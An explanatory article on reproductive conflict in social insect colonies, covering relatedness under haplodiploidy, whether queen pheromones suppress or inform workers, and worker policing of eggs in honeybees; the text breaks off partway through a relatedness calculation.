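# Queen control, worker policing and reproductive monopoly in social insect colonies

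## Who in a colony can breed, and why do their interests differ?

A honeybee colony consists of one queen, tens of thousands of workers and, in the warmer months, a smaller number of males. The workers are the queen's daughters. They build the comb, forage, guard the entrance and feed the larvae, and they hardly ever breed, although they all have ovaries that can produce eggs. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) gives the share of workers that try to lay as 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, which is about four to 35 bees in a colony of 35,000 workers.

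The true figure is probably near the bottom of the range. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, dissected 3,176 workers from three colonies with queens. The ovaries were completely undeveloped in 96.5 per cent of them, and none carried a full-sized egg. If one worker in 1,000 laid eggs, a sample of that size should have included about three layers.

In most colonies of ants, bees, wasps and termites, one or a few individuals do nearly all the breeding and the rest help them. Biologists call these two kinds of individual castes. The queen is the specialised breeder, and workers are helpers that mostly do not breed. A colony with a functioning queen is queenright, and one that has lost her is queenless. Any female honeybee larva can become a queen or a worker, depending on what adult workers feed her rather than on her genes. A queen mates early in adulthood and uses the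 stored sperm for the rest of her life. Workers in most ants, honeybees, stingless bees and vespine wasps (hornets, yellowjackets and their relatives) have lost the ability to mate but still have ovaries (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks 2004, *When Resistance Is Useless*).

### How an unmated worker can have sons

For most animals, losing the ability to mate would end the matter. It does not for the Hymenoptera, the insect order of ants, bees and wasps, because of the way they determine sex. An egg that sperm has fertilised carries two sets of chromosomes and normally becomes a female. An unfertilised egg carries one set and becomes a male. This system, haplodiploidy, means that a male has a mother but no father, and that he can have daughters but no sons. It also means that a worker who has never mated can lay eggs that develop, and that those eggs become her sons. (In a few populations, notably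 the Cape honeybee of South Africa, unmated workers can produce daughters as well, through a process called thelytoky.)

So the question whether a honeybee worker can breed has two answers. She cannot ordinarily have daughters, and she can have sons.

A termite colony has a king as well as a queen, and its workers may be male or female. Termites of both sexes have a father and two sets of chromosomes, so they are not haplodiploid. The relatedness calculations for sons and nephews below therefore apply only to ants, bees and wasps.

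### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection ordinarily favours traits that increase an individual's own reproduction, which makes a caste of helpers hard to explain. The standard explanation, from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, is that a gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives that carry copies of it, even if the bearer has fewer offspring as a result. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced the term inclusive fitness for what selection tends to increase: an individual's own reproduction plus its effect on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

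The condition for an act of help to spread is now known as Hamilton's rule:

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost to the helper, measured in offspring it gives up, and *B* is the benefit to the relative, measured in extra offspring. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the two are to share genes than two individuals drawn at random from the population. For selection to favor helping, the relative must gain more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up if *r* is 0.5, and more than four if *r* is 0.25. By the same rule, selection works against a selfish act when its cost to a relative, multiplied by *r*, exceeds the gain to the actor (Trivers and Hare, 1976, *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*). The rule describes which genes become more common over many generations and does not require insects to count anything.

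Workers mostly help by rearing their mother's young. For this case, Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes Hamilton's rule with two relatednesses. Selection favours this help when the number of extra siblings reared, times relatedness to siblings, exceeds the number of offspring forgone, times relatedness to offspring.

### Relatedness inside the colony

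A worker's relatedness to a given relative is the probability that the relative carries, by descent, the same copy of a gene picked at random in the worker. The calculation assumes that the queen's mates are unrelated to her and to one another.

The worker's own son receives one of her two copies of each gene, so the chance that he has the chosen one is 0.5.

A worker's relatedness to her brother, a son of the queen, is 0.25. A given copy of one of her genes came from the queen with probability 0.5, and the queen passed that same copy to her son with probability 0.5, so he carries it with probability 0.25. If the copy came from the worker's father, her brother cannot have inherited it, because he has no father.

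A worker's relatedness to her nephews depends on her relatedness to her sisters. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so his sperm are genetically identical, and two workers with the same father share all the genes he gave them. Those genes are half of each worker's total, so they contribute 0.5 × 1 to the sisters' relatedness. The other half comes from the queen, and sisters share on average half of it, which adds 0.5 × 0.5. Full sisters are therefore related by 0.75, while half-sisters, who have different fathers, share genes only through the queen and are related by 0.25. A sister passes half her genes to her son, so a worker is related by 0.375 to a full sister's son and by 0.125 to a half-sister's son.

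The literature also gives a doubled set of values, with sons at 1, brothers at 0.5, full sisters' sons at 0.75 and half-sisters' sons at 0.25. Ratnieks explains the difference in the lecture slides *Kin value*. The doubled figures are regression relatednesses, which measure how closely the recipient's genotype follows the donor's. A son's value is 1 because all his genes come from his mother. The smaller figures, called "life-for-life" relatednesses, also account for the fact that a male passes on fewer genes to distant generations than a female does, because he leaves no sons. Ratnieks shows this with a simple calculation in which a marked set of genes starts out in all the females of a population and none of the males. If queens produce all the males, the marked genes settle after some generations at two-thirds of the total. Females therefore contribute twice as much as males, and halving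 the value of every male gives the life-for-life scale.

The factor of a half depends on that condition. Males gain value when workers produce some of them, and the two sexes have equal value when workers produce all the males. The adjustment applies equally to sons, brothers and nephews, so it doesn't change which of them a worker is most related to.

What does change the order is the number of males the queen has mated with. Two workers picked at random always share 0.25 through their mother. They share a further 0.5 if they have the same father, and with *k* equally successful fathers the chance of that is 1/*k*. Average relatedness among workers is therefore

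*r* = 0.25 + 0.5/*k*

A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is half her average relatedness to the workers themselves. Her relatedness to a brother stays the same however many males the queen mates with, because males have no father.

| Effective mating frequency, *k* | Worker to worker | Worker to another worker's son | Worker to brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
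| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Fathers seldom sire equal shares of a queen's daughters, so *k* is an effective number of mates rather than a simple count. If a queen mates twice but one male fathers 90 per cent of her daughters, the workers are related by about 0.66 and *k* is only about 1.2. In honeybees, the exact count makes little difference to relatedness. Ratnieks and Wenseleers use about ten mates, while Visscher gives ten to 20 groups of full sisters in the colony of a naturally mated queen. Doubling *k* from ten to 20 lowers relatedness only from 0.30 to 0.275, and it cannot fall below 0.25 however many mates the queen has.

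A worker is more related to a full sister (0.75) than to a daughter of her own (0.5), and Hamilton thought this might help to explain why social life had evolved so often in the Hymenoptera. Trivers and Hare showed that this advantage disappears if she divides her effort equally between sisters and brothers. She is related to brothers by only 0.25, so the siblings she helps are related to her by 0.5 on average, the same as her own offspring. Haplodiploidy by itself therefore gives her no reason to stay at home, unless she can favour sisters over brothers or replace some of the brothers with sons.

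Even so, selection easily favours helping when the queen has mated only once. Relatedness to siblings and relatedness to offspring cancel in Bourke's version of the rule, so a worker need only be slightly better at rearing siblings than at rearing offspring on her own. With ten mates, average relatedness to siblings drops to 0.275, which makes helping much harder to favour. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, already found it surprising that honeybee workers, with an estimated eight fathers among them, were so devoted. He suggested that once a worker caste is well established, a rebel has little chance because she is small, she cannot found a colony alone, and the other workers are likely to kill her.

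### Four conflicts over breeding

Colony members are related closely enough to make helping worthwhile, but too unevenly for their interests to be the same. Bourke distinguishes potential conflict, in which different outcomes would be best for different parties, from actual conflict, in which those differences lead to behaviour such as fighting. The numbers above establish only potential conflict.

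One conflict is over who produces the males. Queens and workers are each related to their own sons by 0.5, but the queen is related to workers' sons, and workers to the queen's sons, by only 0.25. On relatedness alone, each female would do best if the males were her own. Trivers and Hare add that a mother can gain from a daughter who stays to help and has a few sons, but would gain more from one who helps and has none. Hamilton noted that laying male eggs is also the simplest selfish step for a worker, since she need not mate. Selection does not favor laying by every worker, because layers work less and a colony with no one working would die. Conflict among workers depends on the queen's number of mates, *k*. When *k* is above two, a worker is more related to the queen's sons than to the average nephew, which gives workers a genetic reason to destroy one another's eggs.

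Another conflict is over which larvae become queens. A female larva that becomes a queen can have daughters related to her by 0.5. If she becomes a worker, the next generation of females will come from her sisters, and a full sister's daughter is related to her by 0.375, a half-sister's by 0.125. The larva therefore benefits from becoming a queen in many cases where the colony would benefit more from another worker. Honeybee colonies need very few queens, and about one female larva in 10,000 becomes one, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers.

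When the queen dies or fails, conflict can arise over who replaces her. In species whose helpers can still mate, each candidate would do better by breeding herself, because she is more closely related to her own offspring (0.5) than to a full sister's (0.375), but they cannot all succeed. Bourke regards queen replacement as a principal conflict at the origin of insect societies, when helpers were not yet committed to their caste. Honeybee workers cannot replace the queen themselves but raise a new one from a larva, and each would benefit if that larva were her own full sister. Bourke argues that this potential conflict does not become an actual one because workers cannot effectively tell full sisters from half-sisters within the colony.

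Finally, some colonies have several breeders, which may disagree about how to share the egg-laying. Each gains from a larger share until the struggle damages the nest they all depend on. Biologists call the inequality in their shares reproductive skew. Hamilton saw that such colonies were awkward for his theory. If several queens start each new nest together, generation after generation, some nestmates may end up almost unrelated, and selfishness should spread. Yet many of these species, including tropical wasps of the genus *Polybia*, were abundant and successful.

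*Conflict resolutions in insect societies* (Ratnieks, Foster and Wenseleers, 2006) classifies the conflicts slightly differently and includes another, over how much a colony should invest in males and how much in young queens, which concerns the sex of the brood more than its parentage. Termites also have conflicts over caste, succession and sharing, but unmated termite workers cannot produce sons to compete with the queen's.

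### Three grounds for not breeding

A worker with idle ovaries may be idle for quite different reasons, and it helps to fix the terms before looking at any evidence.

Incapacity means that a worker cannot reproduce, however much she would gain by it. She may have no ovaries, be unable to mate, or lack some other organ or behaviour that breeding requires.

Deterrence means that a worker could lay eggs but would not benefit, because other members of the colony would destroy them or attack her. Their actions make the cost of abstaining, *C* in Hamilton's rule, small. Wenseleers and colleagues call the resulting restraint acquiescence. In their model, it evolves over generations rather than through each worker weighing her chances. Where worker-laid eggs rarely survive, selection favours workers that do not activate their ovaries.

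Self-restraint means that a worker is not inclined to breed even though her eggs would have a fair chance of surviving. She gives up offspring by abstaining, but the benefit to her relatives outweighs that loss. This corresponds to what Ratnieks and Wenseleers call voluntary altruism, the amount of helping that selection would favour if nobody coerced the workers. Deterrence and self-restraint can look identical in an undisturbed nest, but they differ in what workers would evolve to do if the coercion stopped.

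Destroying an egg stops it from becoming an adult, but this is not any of the three. If the worker keeps laying, the destruction has not deterred her.

Ratnieks and colleagues use a related classification, but theirs covers forces that reduce conflict (kinship, coercion and constraint) rather than states of the worker. The two classifications only partly overlap. For instance, nurses coerce a larva when they give her too little food to become a queen, but the resulting adult cannot live as a queen and so does not need to be deterred from it.

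The same insect may fail to breed for more than one reason. An ordinary honeybee worker has no daughters because she cannot mate, but that does not explain why she has no sons.

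## Do queen pheromones suppress workers or inform them?

When a honeybee colony loses its queen, some workers develop their ovaries and lay eggs. Chemicals from a queen's body can prevent much of this even when she is absent. Biologists call such a chemical or blend a queen pheromone, but they disagree about why workers respond to it.

According to the queen control hypothesis, the pheromone suppresses workers that would gain by breeding. The alternative is that it is an honest signal, which reliably indicates that a fertile queen is present, and that workers who stop breeding in response pass on more copies of their genes than those who continue. If the pheromone suppresses workers, they are nearly incapable of breeding, though they may recover. If it is a signal, workers could lay eggs but abstain, either because this benefits their relatives enough (self-restraint) or because other workers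 would destroy the eggs (deterrence).

### The honeybee queen's blend

Queen mandibular pheromone (QMP) is a mixture of five substances that a honeybee queen produces in her mandibular glands, a pair of glands in her head near the jaws. The main ingredient is an acid called 9-ODA. The others are the two mirror-image forms of a similar acid, 9-HDA, and smaller amounts of two aromatic compounds, HOB and HVA. *Age and QMP exposure affect the nutritional preferences of caged Apis mellifera* (Bracuti, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) gives one queen's daily output as about 262 micrograms of 9-ODA, 105 of 9-HDA, 26 of HOB and less than three of HVA.

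Chemists later added four more compounds: methyl oleate, linolenic acid, palmityl alcohol and coniferyl alcohol. Of these four, only coniferyl alcohol comes from the mandibular glands. The full blend of at least nine compounds is called queen retinue pheromone, after the workers that gather around the queen to lick and feed her. *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production* (McAfee, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) lists all nine. Attracting a retinue is a releaser effect, an immediate change in behaviour, while holding back the development of workers' ovaries is a primer effect, a slower change in physiology. *Identification of a queen primer pheromone in higher termites* draws the same distinction for termites, which have their own royal pheromones.

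An experiment in *New insights into honey bee (Apis mellifera) pheromone communication* suggests that 9-ODA does not do most of the suppressing, even though it makes up about two-thirds of the mandibular blend by weight. Researchers compared intact queens with queens whose mandibular glands they had removed. Intact queens carried about 159 micrograms of 9-ODA and 150 of 9-HDA, while the operated queens had no detectable 9-ODA and about 39 micrograms of 9-HDA. Among the 1,100 workers sampled, those caged with either kind of queen activated their ovaries much less than those caged without one, and the two kinds of queen did not differ significantly in their effect.

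Queens also secrete pheromone from glands in the abdomen, and the brood adds further inhibitors, the volatile compound (E)-β-ocimene and a mixture of ten esters. The system is therefore highly redundant, which fits either hypothesis. Workers would find it harder to evolve resistance to several suppressive compounds than to one, and several indicators of fertility would be more reliable than one.

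### From the pheromone to the ovary

Researchers only partly understand how the mandibular blend stops a worker's ovaries from developing. Bracuti and colleagues point to Notch signalling, a pathway through which neighbouring cells influence one another's development. The blend activates this pathway in workers. It also acts on the brain. McAfee, Alcazar Magaña and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in honeybee queen pheromones revealed by LC-MS/MS*, describe earlier work in which the whole blend reduced workers' dopamine receptors and physical activity, while HVA alone seemed to act on those receptors much as dopamine does. The steps that would connect these brain changes to the ovary are still unknown.

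Queen pheromone may act on workers' ovaries partly through nutrition. Bracuti and colleagues kept newly emerged workers in cages of 100, gave 62 cages a tenth of a queen's daily output of mandibular pheromone, and gave 70 cages only the solvent. As expected, the exposed bees had less active ovaries. They also ate more sugar, but not more pollen, and the difference in sugar intake was greatest from the fourth to the sixth day. One explanation is that the pheromone triggers an evolutionarily old response to starvation. Another is that it switches on part of the dormant state in which honeybees pass the winter, when neither queens nor workers reproduce. Food also has its own effect, since workers given only sugar did not activate their ovaries with or without pheromone.

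Some of the genes that respond to queen pheromones may be the same in distantly related insects. In *Comparative transcriptomics of social insect queen pheromones*, Holman, Helanterä and colleagues (2019) exposed workers of two ant and two bee species to queen pheromones and found that many genes responded consistently.

### Waxy signals in ants and wasps

Ants and wasps mostly rely on a different class of chemicals, called cuticular hydrocarbons. These form a waxy layer that covers an insect's body and keeps it from drying out, and the mix varies with colony, caste and fertility. They hardly evaporate, so a worker generally has to touch the queen, or something that carries her hydrocarbons, to detect them.

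For a long time, the evidence that queen pheromones affect workers' fertility was indirect. Queens and workers had different chemical profiles, and workers could tell them apart. In 2014 van Oystaeyen, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Conserved class of queen pheromones stops social insect workers from reproducing*, tested synthetic versions on a wasp, a bumblebee and a desert ant. Two of the compounds were straight chains of 27 and 29 carbon atoms, and another was a 29-carbon chain with a small side branch. In queenless groups of common wasps and Iberian ants, these compounds cut the odds that a worker had fully developed ovaries by a factor of two to seven compared with the solvent alone, according to a figure legend quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Fertility signals in ants, bees and wasps have deep common origins* (2014). If a worker would otherwise have an even chance of fully developed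 ovaries, a twofold cut in the odds lowers that chance to one in three, and a sevenfold cut lowers it to one in eight.

Van Oystaeyen and colleagues then compared compounds associated with female fertility in 64 species of social insect. They found saturated hydrocarbons in lineages that had evolved queens and workers independently, and concluded that queen pheromones evolved from fertility cues already present in solitary ancestors. *Conservation of Queen Pheromones Across Two Species of Vespine Wasps* extends the result to the Saxon wasp, in which a blend of similar queen hydrocarbons also inhibits workers.

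Bees fit the pattern less well. The honeybee's main queen pheromone compounds are not hydrocarbons. Steitz, Brandt and colleagues (2019) found in *Queen Recognition Signals in Two Primitively Eusocial Halictid Bees* that queens of one sweat bee species differ chemically from workers mainly in having more macrocyclic lactones, which are ring-shaped molecules. The review *The Evolution of Queen Pheromone Production and Detection* separates most ants and wasps from most bees and termites by the chemistry of their queen pheromones.

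Bumblebees have caused the most argument. Holman (2014), in *Bumblebee size polymorphism and worker response to queen pheromone*, repeated the bumblebee test blind and confirmed that a 25-carbon hydrocarbon reduces ovary development in *Bombus terrestris*, the buff-tailed bumblebee. Others disputed the effect. *Conserved queen pheromones in bumblebees* defends it, counting seven species in which synthetic queen-like hydrocarbons had affected workers' ovaries. *Chemical communication is not sufficient to explain reproductive inhibition in the bumblebee* argues the claim in its title for *Bombus impatiens*, a North American relative.

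### Why control might not last

*The role of queen pheromones in social insects* (Keller and Nonacs, 1993) turned many biologists against queen control. Its evolutionary argument would apply to any compound. If a pheromone made workers sterile when they would pass on more genes by laying, a mutation that made workers insensitive to it would spread. Selection would then favor queens that produced more of the pheromone, or a new one, and workers that resisted that in turn. *Honest and dishonest communication in social Hymenoptera* (Heinze and d'Ettorre, 2009) adds that this arms race would lower the performance of the whole colony, so selection would also act against colonies engaged in it.

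Selection should not favour workers who ignore an honest signal, because they would do worse than those who respond to it. This can be true even if the queen and workers have different interests. On relatedness alone, a honeybee worker should prefer a son to a brother. But if other workers will eat her egg, or if laying takes too much of her work away from the colony, she may still do best to abstain while the queen is healthy. In that case, she benefits from knowing the queen's condition.

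Heinze and d'Ettorre mention that honeybee workers pick up the queen's pheromone and spread it through the hive, which supports the view that it informs them. It would be odd for workers to spread a substance that harmed them all, and less odd if it carried information the whole colony needed.

However, this argument assumes that workers can evolve insensitivity with little loss of fitness. If the pheromone acts through a pathway that a worker needs for something else, she may be unable to lose the response without losing that function too. Biologists call this sensory exploitation, and the honeybee blend is a plausible case. Bracuti and colleagues note that the blend also suppresses reproduction in fruit flies, whose lineage split from that of bees almost 370 million years ago. A fruit fly gains nothing by responding to a honeybee queen, so the response must depend on something the two insects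 share, possibly Notch signalling or the reaction to starvation. This shows that the blend can suppress an insect that does not benefit. Honeybee workers may not be worse off for responding, though, since an honest signal could have evolved from the same ancient sensitivity.

Villalta, Abril and colleagues (2018), in *Queen Control or Queen Signal in Ants*, reviewed the ant evidence 25 years after Keller and Nonacs and found no clear grounds for rejecting control. Much of the difficulty is that both hypotheses predict the result of the standard experiment, in which researchers give synthetic pheromone to queenless workers and fewer ovaries develop. A suppressive chemical should work without the queen, and workers that normally benefit from responding to the queen's signal should also respond to a synthetic copy. A correlation between pheromone and fertility is not decisive either, because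 a weak queen might be worse at control.

Brunner, Kroiss and colleagues (2011), in *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants*, predict that an arms race should produce complicated blends that diverge quickly between populations and species, whereas honest signals should change slowly. The recurrence of saturated hydrocarbons across 64 species fits slow change much better. This is probably the best comparative evidence for honest signalling in ants and wasps, but it is weaker than it first appears. A class of compounds can persist while the particular blend changes, and a suppressive compound might also persist if becoming insensitive to it reduced workers' fitness. The honeybee's elaborate and unusual blend looks more like the product of an arms race.

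### What stops a queen or worker from bluffing

If workers stop breeding whenever they detect a fertility signal, a queen with low fertility could gain by exaggerating hers, and a worker could gain by imitating a queen. Biologists have proposed several mechanisms that might prevent this deception.

A fertility signal may be honest because it takes a lot of resources to make, so only a well-fed and fertile female can produce much of it. The risk of attack may also keep it honest. *The origin and evolution of queen and fertility signals in Corbiculate bees* cites two ant species in which workers recognise egg-laying workers by the particular alkenes (hydrocarbons with a double bond) they produce, and attack them. Such attacks would discourage a worker from falsely signalling fertility, but would do little to stop an established queen from overstating hers, since workers do not ordinarily attack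 her for smelling fertile.

The remaining explanation is that the same hormones may govern both egg production and the signal, leaving a female unable to change one without the other. Oliveira, Vollet-Neto and colleagues (2017), in *Hormonal pleiotropy helps maintain queen signal honesty in a highly eusocial wasp*, treated common wasp workers with methoprene, which mimics juvenile hormone, a regulator of insect development and reproduction. The workers acquired a queen-like hydrocarbon profile and overproduced known queen pheromones. The link may differ between species. *Vapor-phase (S)-methoprene alters cuticular hydrocarbons in the Argentine ant* reports that the same chemical reduced queens' monomethyl alkanes, a group of hydrocarbons, by 19 per cent. *A Common Regulatory Architecture Shapes Queen Chemical Signals Across Multiple Exocrine Sites*, a study of bumblebee queens' glands, treats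 the idea that such signals cannot be faked as still needing tests.

### Do honeybee workers judge the queen's ovaries?

Researchers have usually proposed that a honeybee queen's pheromones signal the size of her ovaries. Earlier studies found that workers were more attracted to queens with larger ovaries, but those queens also differed in age or in how they had mated. In 2024 McAfee and colleagues separated these factors using a routine beekeeping practice, replacing queens.

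Researchers introduced 150 mated queens to queenless colonies in three groups of 50. One group was 10 to 12 days old. The other two were about a month old; one had been laying freely, and the other had spent 18 days "banked", meaning confined in small cages inside other colonies. Banking shrinks the ovaries. In separate samples of ten queens per group, the banked queens' ovaries were 24 per cent lighter than those of free queens of the same age and 27 per cent lighter than those of the young queens. If workers preferred large ovaries, they should have rejected banked queens more often. At the end of summer, 90 per cent of banked queens were still in place, compared with 76 per cent of the young queens. The difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07), but it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

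HVA did rise with ovary mass, so it carried accurate information that the workers apparently did not use. 9-HDA may be a better candidate for a fertility signal. It was more abundant in the older queens, and earlier work had found that it tends to be higher in queens that can lay fertilised eggs than in queens of the same age that produce only males. 9-ODA, the main ingredient, did not differ between those two kinds of queen, which counts against the idea that it signals fertility.

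These results count against one version of the honest signal hypothesis, but they don't support queen control. They are also limited, because workers' decision to accept an unfamiliar queen is different from their decision to keep their own ovaries inactive, and a banked queen's ovaries can regrow once she starts laying again.

McAfee and colleagues returned to ovary size in a 2025 study. They built on findings that virus infections shrink queens' ovaries and that colonies whose queens carry more virus are more likely to rear replacements. They caged 27 young queens with about 100 workers each. Nine queens received live virus, nine inactivated virus and nine saline. Of seven pheromone components measured in the queens' heads a week later, only methyl oleate declined significantly as the amount of virus increased. It also tended to be lower in queens with smaller ovaries, but that trend was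 not significant after correction for the number of tests.

In a field experiment with 32 colonies, queens injected with live virus had no more of it seven weeks later than the controls, so the researchers could only look for correlations. In the 29 queens they analysed, methyl oleate varied with ovary mass, but no pheromone component varied significantly with virus load. A comparison of ten caged and ten uncaged queens helped to show the direction of causation. The caged queens had smaller ovaries and less methyl oleate even though they had not been infected, so a drop in egg production seems to be enough to lower methyl oleate.

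To test whether workers respond to methyl oleate, researchers split 15 colonies into 30 queenless ones and gave ten no pheromone, ten the mandibular blend, and ten the blend with methyl oleate. After 52 hours they counted the special cells in which workers rear new queens. Colonies given both had significantly fewer of these cells than untreated colonies. Those given only the blend had somewhat fewer, but the difference from untreated colonies was not significant.

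The trial suggests that methyl oleate contributes to the effect but does not establish how much. The evidence is that one treatment differed significantly from the control and the other did not, which is weaker than a clear difference between the two treatments. No group received methyl oleate alone, and the dose was roughly ten times what the researchers took to be a queen's daily equivalent. The trial also tested whether workers would rear a queen, not whether they would lay eggs themselves.

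The two studies are in some tension. The caged and uncaged queens in the 2025 study came from the 2024 experiment. The 2024 analysis found no difference in their methyl oleate because it did not separate the compound from others with nearly the same structure. The 2025 analysis separated them and showed that caged queens had less methyl oleate than uncaged queens of the same age, yet colonies had accepted the caged queens at least as readily. Perhaps the level recovers quickly after release, or workers respond to it differently in a newcomer. McAfee and colleagues regard their mechanism as compatible with both hypotheses: when methyl oleate falls, workers may be escaping control, or they may be learning that the queen is failing.

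### A bee whose daughters can leave

A better test would use workers that have an alternative to helping. *Megalopta genalis*, a sweat bee of Central and South America, nests in dead sticks. *Cryptic extended brood care in the facultatively eusocial sweat bee Megalopta genalis* reports that solitary and social nests occur in the same population. In some nests the daughters disperse, mate and breed. In others at least one daughter stays and forages, with her ovaries undeveloped, while her mother does most or all of the breeding.

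Callum Kingwell and William Wcislo published a study of these bees in 2026, *A queen pheromone signals the benefits of cooperation in a flexibly social insect*. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Does Helping Your Mom Pay Off?*, they followed about 450 artificial nests in Panama over several years, filmed marked bees and repeatedly sampled the surface chemicals of living individuals. The queen pheromones were methylalkanes, branched hydrocarbons like some of those in ants and wasps. Their levels were higher in social nests than in solitary ones.

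Smithsonian magazine's *In This Bee Species, Why Do Some Daughters Leave Home* reports that methylalkanes made daughters behave submissively even when no queen was there, hindered the development of their reproductive systems and altered a hormone associated with reproduction. Those findings fit both hypotheses, but others are harder to explain by control. Queens with more methylalkanes later laid more eggs, and their workers gained a greater reproductive benefit from helping. More daughters also stayed in nests where the level was high. Kingwell suggests that queens cannot easily exaggerate their fertility because producing methylalkanes takes a dietary protein that they also need for eggs.

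This comes closer than the honeybee work to measuring whether workers gain by responding, which is the central question. Well-fed queens may still simply have more of everything, including pheromone, eggs and food for the brood. The most direct test would compare daughters that respond to a given level of pheromone with similar daughters that ignore it, and count the relatives each adds to the next generation. Even so, honest signalling is now the better-supported account for a species at such an early stage of social life. Its daughters are hard to manipulate for long because they can fly away and found their own nests.

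### When a queen's scent makes workers lay more

In bumblebees, the effect of a queen's pheromones depends heavily on what else workers can see or smell. Orlova and Amsalem (2021), in *Bumble bee queen pheromones are context-dependent*, found that a queen's surface chemicals inhibited workers' reproduction only when the workers could also see her and had her brood with them, and that none of these three cues worked alone. If the pheromones acted on workers like a drug, the other cues should not matter much.

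Amsalem and Hefetz, in *A social bee can learn a novel queen pheromone*, then tested whether workers could learn a queen's odour. They scented eight buff-tailed bumblebee queens daily while the queens built up their colonies, four with a grape-scented compound and four with an anise-scented one. In a T-shaped maze, workers reared in these colonies later chose their queen's added scent over an unfamiliar one 74 per cent of the time, according to Bohn (2026) in *Bumblebees can learn to associate new smells with their queen*.

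To test the effect on egg-laying, the researchers housed small groups of workers without a queen and exposed them to the learned scent or a control. The scent made no difference to the number of eggs in groups without brood, but in groups with brood, workers exposed to the queen's scent laid more eggs, when the researchers had expected fewer. They suggest that the scent suppresses laying only when combined with other signs of a queen, such as the sight of her, and that without those signs it may start the competition over egg-laying that normally comes late in a bumblebee colony's life.

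That explanation was proposed after the result and needs its own test. The experiment shows that a smell with no built-in meaning can alter workers' reproduction through experience, which a simple drug-like model of control cannot explain. It does not show that learning makes workers better off, or that they learn their response to the queen's natural pheromones. *Behind the Paper*, a commentary on the study, suggests that learning may complement innate recognition rather than replace it. Not all bumblebee signals are inhibitory. *The alkenes Z9-C29 and Z9-C31* (Ge, Ge and colleagues, 2025) identified two hydrocarbons that have the opposite effect.

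### Suppression without a queen

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, has no queens. Its workers produce daughters from unfertilised eggs. The whole colony alternates between laying eggs and caring for larvae, and no worker lays while larvae are present.

Piqueret, Weissflog and colleagues (2026), in *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect*, found a chemical that partly explains why workers lay fewer eggs around larvae. They kept groups of 12 workers in small two-chamber arenas, with larvae either among the workers or in a separate chamber upwind. Workers touching larvae typically laid no eggs. Workers that received only air from the larvae's chamber laid about 0.46 eggs each, compared with 1.08 for workers kept with pupae. Something in the air reduced egg-laying, although contact with pupae might also have increased it in the comparison group.

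The researchers then searched the air around eggs, larvae and pupae and found one volatile compound that only the larvae gave off. It was new to science, and they call it MEHMP. In whole colonies it appeared after the eggs hatched, increased as the larvae grew and declined just before they stopped feeding. In a second experiment, with pupae in every group, synthetic MEHMP reduced laying from 1.00 egg per worker to 0.67. Air from live larvae had the same effect. The synthetic dose was high, equal to the output of perhaps 35 to 71 larvae. Physical contact with larvae still stopped laying altogether, so larvae must have another way to inhibit adults.

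More of the pathway to the ovary is also known in this ant than in the honeybee. Larvae lower an insulin-like hormone in adults, and when researchers raised that hormone, the ants laid eggs even with larvae present. Piqueret and colleagues think MEHMP lowers the hormone, but they have not yet shown this directly.

Members of a clonal colony are almost genetically identical, so they have very little to gain from breeding at one another's expense. Yet a chemical still suppresses their reproduction, strongly enough for the effect to be measured from another chamber. Chemical suppression of egg-laying is therefore not, on its own, evidence that one side has won a conflict. In this ant it probably keeps adults from producing new eggs while there are larvae to feed. Honeybee brood pheromones, by contrast, inhibit workers continuously and do not stop the queen from laying. All stages of brood produce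 them, including sealed pupae, which need no feeding.

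## Why do workers destroy one another's eggs?

Pheromones do not stop every honeybee worker from laying. Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs in colonies with a queen, yet only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. Other workers eat nearly all the worker-laid eggs. Biologists call this worker policing, a term that also covers attacks on workers that are ready to lay.

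The figure of one in 1,000 comes from a colour marker, as Ratnieks explains in the lecture slides *Male Production*. Visscher set up colonies whose queens had two copies of a recessive gene for a pale body and had mated with males of the normal colour. All the queen's sons were pale, since they had only her genes, but half of the workers' sons were normal-coloured. Visscher could therefore look through thousands of males and pick out workers' sons by eye.

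Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing*, showed what happens to the missing eggs. They took queen-laid eggs from queenright colonies and worker-laid eggs from queenless ones, and moved them with forceps into neighbouring male-sized cells. They then put the comb in another colony, above a mesh that let workers through but kept the queen out, so only workers could reach the eggs. An hour later many of the worker-laid eggs had gone and the queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated in this way, and fewer than one worker-laid egg in 100 survived to develop. Workers did not distinguish between larvae of different mothers, so policing is confined to the egg stage. (How they recognise the eggs is a separate problem.)

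Worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies might differ from the few that workers lay when a queen is present. To avoid this problem, Visscher's 1996 study used inherited variants of an enzyme to identify the mothers of about 1,950 male eggs laid in four ordinary queenright colonies. Workers had laid an estimated 2.75 per cent of the eggs collected after two hours, but only 0.29 per cent of those collected after 16 hours. Visscher also measured how fast colonies removed worker-laid eggs, and the rate implies that half disappear in about 27 minutes. Using this rate to work back to the moment of laying gives the estimate that workers lay 7 per cent of male eggs, although the data would fit anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Removal must slow down later, because at a constant rate practically no worker-laid egg would last the three days it needs to hatch.

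### Nephews and brothers

Biologists predicted worker policing before anyone demonstrated it. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Christopher Starr, and Ratnieks worked out the population genetics in 1988. The argument is that if a worker eats another worker's egg and the colony rears a son of the queen instead, she loses a nephew and gains a brother.

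A brother is related to her by 0.25 and another worker's son, on average, by 0.125 + 0.25/*k*, where *k* is the effective mating frequency. Each replacement therefore changes the relatedness of the males she helps to rear by

0.25 − (0.125 + 0.25/*k*) = 0.125 − 0.25/*k*

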